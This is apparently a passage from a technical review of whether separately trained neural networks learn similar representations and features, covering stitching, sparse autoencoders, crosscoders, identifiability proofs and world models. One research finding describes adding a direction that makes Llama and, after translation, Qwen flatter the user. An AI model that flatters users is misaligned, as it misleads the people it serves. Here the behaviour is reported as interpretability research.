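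In the second test, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activations at its last position with the converted vector, and let the model generate text. A trial counted as a success if the text was closer to the original question than to any of the others. With Qwen2 as the source and Phi-3 as the target, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, and none did when the injected vector came from a different question. The two pairings with Mistral as the target had no successes, although they had done just as well in the first test.

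In the successful trials, the target model wrote text that was related to the question but usually did not answer it. After receiving the vector for a question about the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle. The vector for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

The sample is small, and the one positive result is barely statistically significant. The experiment also can't justify the term "architecture-dependent" in the title. FLAN-T5 is the only model with a different kind of architecture, and the failures with Mistral could equally come from its size, its training, the choice of layer or the compression of its weights. The more useful finding is that a good match between representations did not predict whether the target model could use them.

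### What a successful stitch establishes

A successful stitch shows that the sender's representation separates the inputs as the task requires, and that a simple map can convert this information into a form the receiver can use. The theorem about natural latents is weaker in one respect, because it allows the function from Bob's latent to Alice's to be arbitrarily complicated. But a successful stitch doesn't show that the two networks respond to the same thing in the world.

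If each digit in a dataset always appears in its own colour, the digit predicts both colour and shape, and either one is enough to identify the digit. With colour and shape as the two observed parts, the digit is therefore a natural latent, and a network that identifies it by colour shares it with a network that identifies it by shape. But the two networks will give different answers when shown a 7 in the colour that used to mean 3. To show that two networks share a concept of shape, an experimenter has to test them on inputs where shape appears without the features that usually accompany it.

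Translation without paired examples is stronger evidence of similarity between networks than stitching is. Random clusters can pass a stitching test because the connecting layer is trained with labels, from which it can learn where to send each cluster. Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec don't use such labels, so if the clusters in two models were arranged at random, there would be no way to match them. The success of these methods is therefore evidence that text-embedding models share an overall layout. They don't yet provide evidence about any particular concept, because they translate the whole vector at once without identifying which part of it stands for what.

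## Do different networks learn the same individual features?

Even if someone can translate one network's vectors into another's, the two networks may divide the information in those vectors into different features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in a picture, that a network represents by one neuron or one direction in its representation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which researchers call feature universality.

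Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Their examples included curve detectors, which respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. The second kind probably helps a network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers found both kinds in networks of several designs, and a few such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether these features were typical.

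They also warned that two neurons whose activations correlate strongly may still detect different features. For example, a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies will often be active on the same pictures. To establish universality, one would have to work out what a feature responds to, show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, forms in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features.

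### Why overall similarity does not settle it

Two networks can arrange their inputs identically and still have no neuron in common. In a hypothetical example, network A has one neuron for "animal" and one for "large", and network B has the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | A: "animal" | A: "large" | B: neuron 1 | B: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
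| elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| toy car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lorry | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Every distance is the same in both networks, so neighbour overlap and CKA would both be perfect. But B's first neuron gives the same value for an elephant and a toy car, and its second gives the same value for a mouse and a lorry.

Network B contains a direction for "animal", because adding its two numbers gives 1.41 for both animals and 0 for both vehicles. It also contains a direction for every other mixture of the two properties. Universality is therefore a substantial claim only if something distinguishes the directions a network really uses from the rest. Researchers have tried two candidates, the neurons and the directions that give the sparsest description of the data.

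### Matching neurons

Li and colleagues paired neurons only across image classifiers of the same design. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matches across a more varied group of vision models, including image classifiers and image generators. They found neurons in different models that respond to the same regions of the same pictures.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such matches are across five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and classed only 1–5% of the neurons as universal.

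This low figure doesn't prove that the networks share few features, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also found a dedicated car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads its output over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Two networks might have the same features but combine them differently in their neurons, so researchers need a way to separate the features before they can compare them.

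### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good dictionary might describe a language model's vector for this headline as a weighted sum of the features "tennis", "Djokovic", "Nadal", "England" and "decisive victory".

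In a common version, an encoder turns the network's vector x into a list z with one entry per feature, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z + b′

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and each entry of z measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active. Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries have 131,072 features for vectors of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers, and at most 128 features can be active at once.

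The limit on active features favours some directions over others. In the table above, describing all four inputs takes four non-zero numbers with network A's axes and five with network B's. A method that minimises the number of non-zero numbers would therefore select "animal" and "large" even if applied only to network B.

Features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their features. If both dictionaries describe the same network, researchers can pair features by comparing their directions. Directions in two different networks are not comparable, so researchers usually run both networks on the same text and pair the features whose activations correlate best.

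### Features in different networks

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used the second method on pairs of language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating words had nothing in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. They then tested whether the remaining features had a similar arrangement in both models. For the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, a score based on the best linear alignment was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when features were paired at random. RSA gave only 0.195, but this was also far above the random score of 0.0004.

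Groups of features with related meanings also matched. Across two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same features. But the filters usually left only about 20% of the pairs, and 7% for two Llama models, so the high scores apply only to features that already had a plausible partner.

Another approach is to train one dictionary on several networks at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a plain vision transformer. In each training step, they turned the activations of one randomly chosen model into a list of features, then tried to reconstruct the activations of all three models from that list. Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 were active about equally often in every model.

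Being active equally often in each model is a weak standard, because a feature could be active on different images in each one. Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature that was active in one model was active in the other two at the same spot in the same image. The average was 27–34%, depending on the model, but above 50% for roughly the hundred most important features. The features that contributed most to reconstruction were usually shared by the models. Some features were active only in DINOv2, including several for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

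A crosscoder is a similar tool, developed at Anthropic, that gives every feature one direction in model A and another in model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain how to tell whether a feature is shared. They compare the lengths of its two directions, d_A and d_B:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature helps reconstruct both models equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means it belongs almost entirely to one of them.

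Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Adding a certain direction to Llama's representation makes it flatter the user. They used the shared features of their crosscoder to translate this direction into Qwen's representation, and adding it there made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. This is good evidence that the two models share something about flattery, because the direction had not come from the crosscoder and it affected what Qwen wrote.

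They also found features in only one of the models. One feature in Qwen controlled whether it followed the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. To find such features reliably, they had to modify the crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one. In tests on artificial data, it learned shared features before those unique to one model. The modified version, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, found more of the unique features but also produced more false alarms.

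The number of shared features in a crosscoder is therefore a poor measure of how much two models have in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models with different architectures and likewise finds that ordinary crosscoders overestimate how much models share when their activations differ a lot.

Another problem is that a crosscoder adds the contributions of both models together to get a single list of features, so the models agree by construction (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*). On vision models, the crosscoder scored 0.794 for how well the features matched, but the score fell to 0 when the researchers computed the list from each model separately.

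They also showed that translating between models is different from matching their features, much as one can translate a sentence without matching it word for word. Dictionaries trained to translate scored 0.728 for translation but only 0.217 for matching features, while those trained to match features scored 0.140 for translation and 0.602 for matching.

Dictionaries trained for both goals did well on both, with scores of 0.732 and 0.795, even when only 1% of the training examples were matched pairs. So at least one set of features describes all these vision models well. However, only 23–38% of the features in Thasarathan and colleagues' shared dictionary had a reasonably close match in a dictionary trained on a single model, so training on one model doesn't necessarily produce the same set.

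### Two dictionaries for one network

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well two dictionaries match when they describe the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

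Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were intelligible, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a representation, not a list of the features the network uses.

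If two dictionaries for one network share 42% of their features, then two networks with exactly the same features could also appear to share only 42%. A poor match between networks may therefore result from the dictionaries rather than the networks, and the crosscoder results show that a good match may too. Learning about the networks requires knowing which features a dictionary would find again if retrained.

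### Which features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. (Their count is more generous than Paulo and Belrose's, because it compares only decoder directions and lets several features have the same partner.)

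Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, while unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the representation each time, so they were not simply noise. This could happen if a network stores several related properties in a single plane. Many pairs of axes describe a plane about equally well, so each training run may settle on a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, whereas features in the plane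 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that all instability in real networks has the same cause. Where it does, it may be better to ask whether two networks share the plane than whether they share a particular feature.

As a control, the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so stability reflects something that the network learned. Automatic explanations of features were not a reliable way to distinguish the trained network from the random one, because the random network's features could also receive plausible explanations. Stability also depends on the choice of tool. An older type of autoencoder found a dictionary with 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

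The amount of training data also affects which features a dictionary learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The dictionary trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as the reference, so accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the same features. Some features remain unstable even with much more data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

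### Is there one right dictionary?

Peng and colleagues take a more optimistic view. They suppose that every vector f(x) in a network is exactly a sum of a few "atomic" features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, and at most K of the M features are active for any input. They prove that this dictionary is, in a strong sense, the only efficient one if the inputs cover every combination of K features in enough varied strengths. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary can describe every vector exactly only if some inputs need at least twice as many active features.

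Their example is someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for "tree by a pavement" would save space, but describing a lone tree would take that word plus another for "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" save more space once each can occur alone.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. Under further assumptions about the data, such a dictionary should still recover the most common features, and a larger one should recover more. Many features of a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two models that turn text into vectors, one from Google and one from Nvidia. For the Google model, 73% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. For the Nvidia model, 69% did.

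Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. This suggests that a preference for sparse descriptions makes features depend less on the data.

The theory also offers an explanation for why a feature for a broad category sometimes disappears from a larger dictionary, which has features for narrower categories instead. Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad feature should return in an even larger dictionary, and found examples, including a feature for words beginning with "a". However, the broad features no longer disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more active features at once, so the limit on active features may have caused the disappearance.

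These results make it more plausible that the common features come from the network and not from the tool. They also fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries match less well, if the additional features are mostly rare. But all the matches are between dictionaries for the same model. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the Google and Nvidia models have the same atomic features, and their theorems do not imply that they do. A comparison between networks would be much easier to interpret if it started from features that keep reappearing across each network's dictionaries. Whether such features correspond to natural latents is a separate question.

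### Networks small enough to read

For very small networks, researchers can work out the whole calculation from the weights, without a dictionary. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) trained small networks to combine elements of a group, which is a set of operations that can be carried out one after another. A simple example is the set of moves that turn a clock hand forward by some number of hours. A more complicated example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

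For a clock with n hours, the method they describe works as follows:

1. Turn each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/n, for some whole number k.
2. Combine the points for a and b to get the point for a + b.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is correct.

A network does this for several values of k and adds up the scores. For more complicated groups, it uses matrices instead of points on a circle. Each group has a fixed list of basic sets of matrices that work, just as a clock has a fixed list of useful values of k.

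Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks consistently learned this method. But each network used only some items from the list, and the items it used and the order it learned them in varied arbitrarily between training runs. The researchers called this mixed evidence for universality.

The choice of k can greatly affect similarity scores. For example, suppose two networks each use a single value of k on a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. With k = 1, the neighbours of 3 on the circle are 2 and 4. With k = 2, they are 0 and 6. No number has any of the same neighbours in both networks, so their neighbour overlap is zero, even though they solve the same problem by the same method.

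Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) soon disputed what the networks had learned. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded that the networks rely on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. On this account, a neuron might respond to whether a rearrangement belongs to a certain set, such as all those that put the second object in fourth place. The two accounts are hard to tell apart, because one can also combine a few of the matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' method into a function that detects such a set.

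*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The researchers tested their explanation by using it to prove that a network gets most answers right, which works only if the explanation captures what the network does. For rearrangements of five objects, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

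So even though researchers could inspect every weight, they needed several attempts to identify the features. Whether the networks learned the same thing also depends on the level of description. The possible features are the same for all the networks, but each network learns its own subset. This fits well with Wentworth's reply about snow, that learners may acquire different abstractions from a shared set.

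### The same output from different parts

The group networks were all trained by the same method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares networks that produce the same output but were made in different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so one can display those values as a picture too.

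Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly picked the images they liked and a program made small random changes to the networks that drew them. For each of these networks, Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient-based training to make another network draw the same image. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, the neurons showed recognisable parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons showed jumbled patterns, and changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured, because the network handles one property in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes properties that should be separate.

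This is a clear counterexample to the idea that the same behaviour requires the same features, but it is weaker evidence against universality among large networks. The conventionally trained networks had to reproduce only one image, so their training did not favour representing the mouth separately from the rest of the skull. Training on millions of faces, some with open mouths and some with closed ones, would. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have fractured representations, but they directly compared only these small networks.

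## Why do separately trained networks become similar?

The evolved and the conventionally trained skull networks produce the same image but have very different internal representations, so networks with the same output need not be similar inside. When they are similar, something about the data, the task or the training must cause it. If an existing explanation let us derive which networks will match and in what respect, there would be less left for a theory of abstraction to explain.

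### Many tasks, large capacity and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could make networks alike:

1. Many tasks: every task and every training example rules out some representations. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer places to end up.
2. Large capacity: if there is one best representation, small networks may be unable to express it and will settle for different approximations. Large networks can all reach it, even if their designs differ.
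3. Preference for simple solutions: a large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits. This is partly because engineers add penalties such as weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, but it happens without them too. Huh and colleagues suppose that the tendency grows with size.

These pressures are plausible, and together they would explain why similarity rises with capability. But they only shrink the set of solutions, and a small set can still contain very different representations.

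No number of tasks can remove a difference between networks that amounts to an invertible linear transformation, because a later layer can undo it. Suppose a network represents three inputs as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the nearest neighbour of the first input is the second. If we multiply the first number in every vector by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that number by 10, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, so it does equally well on every task. But the first input is now 10 away from the second and only 2 away from the third, so its nearest neighbour has changed.

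Extra capacity doesn't help explain the similarity, because both versions of the network are the same size. A preference for simplicity might help, but only if we can say which version is simpler. Huh and colleagues offer this preference as a hypothesis and do not derive a particular representation from it. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists several attempts, including singular learning theory, to explain mathematically why training finds robust representations when it could overfit.

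### When similarity measures co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues derive convergence for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each kind of data records the events through a one-to-one function, so every event produces exactly one picture and one piece of text, and either is enough to identify the event.

The learners in this world are contrastive, which means that they learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The argument runs as follows:

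1. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a and b occur close together, and let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each on its own. Their pointwise mutual information is PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].
2. The best way to tell real pairs from random ones is to use the odds that a pair is real. These odds are proportional to the ratio inside the logarithm, so their logarithm is the PMI plus a constant.
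3. The learner scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the PMI, training ends with ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c.
4. A one-to-one function only renames the events, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The PMI of two pictures therefore equals the PMI of the two events behind them, and so does the PMI of the two matching texts.
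5. The image learner and the text learner end up with the same table of similarities, apart from the constant.

For example, suppose cherries and red apples each make up 1% of events. By chance, they would form 0.01% of the pairs. If they form 0.08%, they co-occur eight times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3.

This argument goes much further than the three pressures because it specifies what the shared representation is. But step 4 fails if observations lose information. Suppose green apples also make up 1% of events and co-occur with cherries as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is 0. If the text uses "apple" for both kinds, "apple" makes up 2% of events, and "apple" with "cherry" makes up 0.09% of all pairs, against 0.02% expected by chance. The PMI is log₂ 4.5, or about 2.2. Neither learner has made a mistake, but the image learner has similarities of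 3 and 0 where the text learner has a single similarity of 2.2.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. (Under this assumption, the event is also a natural latent over the picture and the text, since either one determines the event and the event determines both.) The derivation also requires that both kinds of data record events with the same frequencies, although people photograph and write about different things. It applies to contrastive learners, but the language models in the image–text experiment learned to predict the next word. It also predicts identical similarities, a much closer match than anyone has measured.

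To check the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues studied colours. They built one layout of colours from how often pairs of colours occurred together in a set of small photographs, using PMI as the measure of similarity, and built others from language models. They compared these with a standard colour space designed to match the differences people perceive, and all the layouts were roughly the same. Abdou and colleagues had already found the match between language models and human perception, and that it was closer in larger models. Huh and colleagues reproduced that work.

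The colour study is good evidence that co-occurrences in pictures and in text can have the same structure. But colour is a favourable case because three numbers can describe any colour, and most of what photographs and sentences have in common is much more complicated.

### When equal predictions force similar representations

Identifiability theory starts from what networks predict. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks whose last step has the form

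p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, f(x) is the representation in the last layer, and g(y) is a vector that the model stores for each token. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

Suppose that two such networks, one with f and g and the other with f* and g*, assign exactly the same probabilities to every output for every input. The proof that their representations match is short:

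1. For any two outputs y₁ and y₂, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both networks.
2. Take the logarithm of this ratio. The sums cancel, which leaves (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x) = (g\*(y₁) − g\*(y₂)) · f\*(x).
3. Let M be the number of entries in f(x). Write down this equation for M different pairs of outputs and stack the equations to get L f(x) = L\* f\*(x), where the rows of L and L\* are the differences between output vectors.
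4. If both matrices are invertible, then f(x) = L⁻¹L\* f\*(x). A single matrix therefore converts one network's representation into the other's for every input.

Step 4 requires at least M + 1 sufficiently varied outputs. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries in each vector. A classifier with ten labels meets it only if its last layer has nine neurons or fewer.

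The result is proved mathematically, but it guarantees less similarity than it may seem to. The matrix can stretch some directions more than others, so distances between representations, and which ones are nearest neighbours, may still differ between the two networks. The proof covers only the last layer of networks that predict the same outputs, so it does not apply to an image network and a text network.

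Real networks also never make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues found that networks' representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee that the representations are close to linear transformations of each other.

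Nielsen and colleagues construct a counterexample in which each label has a vector that points in its own direction, and inputs with that label cluster around the same direction. A second network has the same clusters in a different order, so trucks might lie next to horses instead of ships. They then lengthen the label vectors in both networks without moving the inputs. Both networks become almost certain of the right label, so their predictions become almost equal. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which would be 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

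The order of the clusters mainly affects the probabilities of wrong answers, such as whether a truck is more likely to be a ship or a horse. KL divergence gives these probabilities almost no weight once they are tiny. (The natural latent theorems have a similar difficulty with agents whose predictions differ slightly.)

Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance between predictions, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that a small value does limit how different the representations can be. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related result for logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Two networks therefore need to have similar log-probabilities even for unlikely answers.

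Something like the counterexample also occurs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with a last layer of only two neurons. The two networks performed almost equally well, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Their predictions were not nearly equal (the KL divergence was about 1.1), so the experiment shows only that equal performance doesn't ensure similar representations, a weaker point than the theorem's. Larger networks may mostly avoid the problem. On artificial data, wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other, by the new distance, and had more similar representations, though identifiability theory does not explain why width has this effect.

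### How training can settle on one solution

If many representations give the same outputs, the training method may determine which one a network learns. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that, in a simple model, this can make the representations of separately trained networks match perfectly.

Their networks are linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Fixed matrices before and after these layers stand for the rest of a larger network. Network A learns from inputs Z_A x and network B from inputs Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices that represent different views of the same data. Both networks learn to predict the same y, which is a linear function of x plus noise. The proof has four main steps:

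1. All solutions with the lowest error compute the same overall function. But one layer can apply any invertible matrix and the next can undo it, so there are infinitely many such solutions, and almost none of them match between networks.
2. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in finite steps, using a few examples at a time. To a first approximation, this is equivalent to minimising E[ℓ] + η · E‖∇ℓ‖², where ℓ is the error on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient (how strongly that example pulls on the weights), and η is the step size.
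3. Among the solutions with the lowest error, minimising the second term leaves only one representation, apart from rotation and scale.
4. When Ziyin and Chuang solve for this representation, Z_A, Z_B and the fixed matrices all drop out. Every layer of A therefore matches every layer of B, with a CKA of exactly 1.

The match here comes from the noise and finite steps of training. None of the three pressures can be the cause. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so they do equally well on every task and none is a simpler function than another. The result also does not depend on the networks' size.

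Ziyin and Chuang also list six things that destroy the perfect match: weight decay, training in infinitely small steps, transforming the outputs y, getting stuck before reaching the lowest error, giving each network some information that the other lacks, and instability that keeps training away from the matching solution. At least two of these are normal for image and text networks, which predict different things and receive different information. The theorem also implies that all of a network's layers are alike, but CKA can usually distinguish the layers of real classifiers. The proof shows that training alone can produce convergence, but its model differs too much from real networks to show that training alone produces convergence in them.

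Shi and colleagues studied the same freedom in a linear autoencoder, which compresses each input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. They proved that if training takes infinitely small steps without weight decay, differences between the starting weights leave permanent differences in the distances, however much data the networks see. With weight decay, two runs on the same data end up with the same distances.

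This is consistent with the claim that weight decay destroys a match, because the two results concern different comparisons. Under weight decay, the solution depends on the form of the inputs, so two runs agree when they receive the same inputs but not when they receive different views.

The experiments on autoencoders confirmed most of this. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of 48 pairs of runs met the standards for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, agreement was reliable from about 4,000 examples. Image classifiers fitted the theory less well. At 250,000 images, all 96 pairs trained without weight decay agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.

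Their other theorem about training compares two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a small idealised world. Both learners discover the same relation between inputs, but they express it on different scales. If the InfoNCE learner places two inputs at a squared distance D, the spectral learner places them at

D′ = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so each input has the same neighbours in both networks. But the largest distance was four times the smallest and is now only about 2.2 times as large, so CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

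This would explain why networks agree more on neighbours than on distances, as Gröger and colleagues reported. The explanation held in the idealised world, but agreement on the order of all distances among just eight inputs required enormous samples. None of the 96 pairs agreed fully at about 270 million examples, and 94 did at about 17 billion.

The prediction failed in real image networks. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks failed the test even for shared neighbours. An order-preserving curve removed only about 15% of the mismatch left by a straight line, while the theory implies it should remove all of it. Such a curve had helped even less with pretrained image and text networks, so a difference of scale is probably not why those networks agree mainly on neighbours.

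### When objects have the same attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer another reason why neighbours might match better than distances. Like Peng and colleagues, they treat a vector as a sum of a few feature directions, one for each attribute of the object:

f(x) = A(z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + noise

Here z(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes x has, and it is the same for every network. The columns of A are the network's directions for the attributes, m(x) lists how strongly the network weights each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

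If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two objects depends mainly on the attributes they share. A cat and a dog might share "animal", "furry" and "pet", while a cat and a lorry share none of these. Cats and dogs will therefore be close in any good network, but how close depends on the weights, which differ between networks. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this in which the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are neighbours, if the noise and the overlap between directions are small.

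Several experiments fit the model. Features extracted from image and text models with sparse autoencoders often matched better than the original vectors did. Removing each model's average vector and rescaling the rest also consistently increased similarity. Language models and text-embedding models matched more closely on common words than on rare ones, and the mismatch grew roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, as sampling errors usually do.

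Bangachev and colleagues give another reason why wider networks get higher CKA scores. Longer vectors have room for more directions that are nearly perpendicular, so the attributes interfere with one another less. Among the 30 models they examined, the directions overlapped less in the wider ones. Width could therefore raise scores partly by making networks more similar, as well as by adding the chance matches that calibration removes.

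The model explains the pattern of agreement better than the other accounts do, but it assumes the most important part, which is that every network uses the same list of attributes. A theory of abstraction is supposed to explain why a network that has only processed pictures should divide the world into the same attributes as one that has only processed text, so the theory and the model would complement each other.

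### When networks predict the same world

Predicting how the world changes might be one source of shared structure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using world models, which are networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Each world model combined a frozen image network, which turned pictures into vectors, with a newly trained predictor. The predictors all had the same design, but the image networks had been trained in different ways: DINOv2 on images alone, SigLIP on images and captions, MAE by filling in hidden parts of images, and a ResNet as a standard classifier.

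The researchers trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and manipulating a rope. They measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference predictor based on DINOv2. The predictors based on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to the reference in most tasks over ten rounds of training, while the one based on the ResNet stayed far from it.

Overlap was usually lower among the early predictors than among the image networks, then often rose during training, so the similarity was not simply copied from the image networks. Some predictors also became more like one another while becoming less like the arrangement in their own image networks, which means they were not simply returning to it. But when training went on for up to 50 rounds, similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

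Stitching gave mixed results. In the maze task, hybrids that joined two predictors after the third layer succeeded 72–90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, hybrids whose early layers came from the MAE-based predictor succeeded at most 2% of the time, while the other hybrids succeeded 42–64% of the time.

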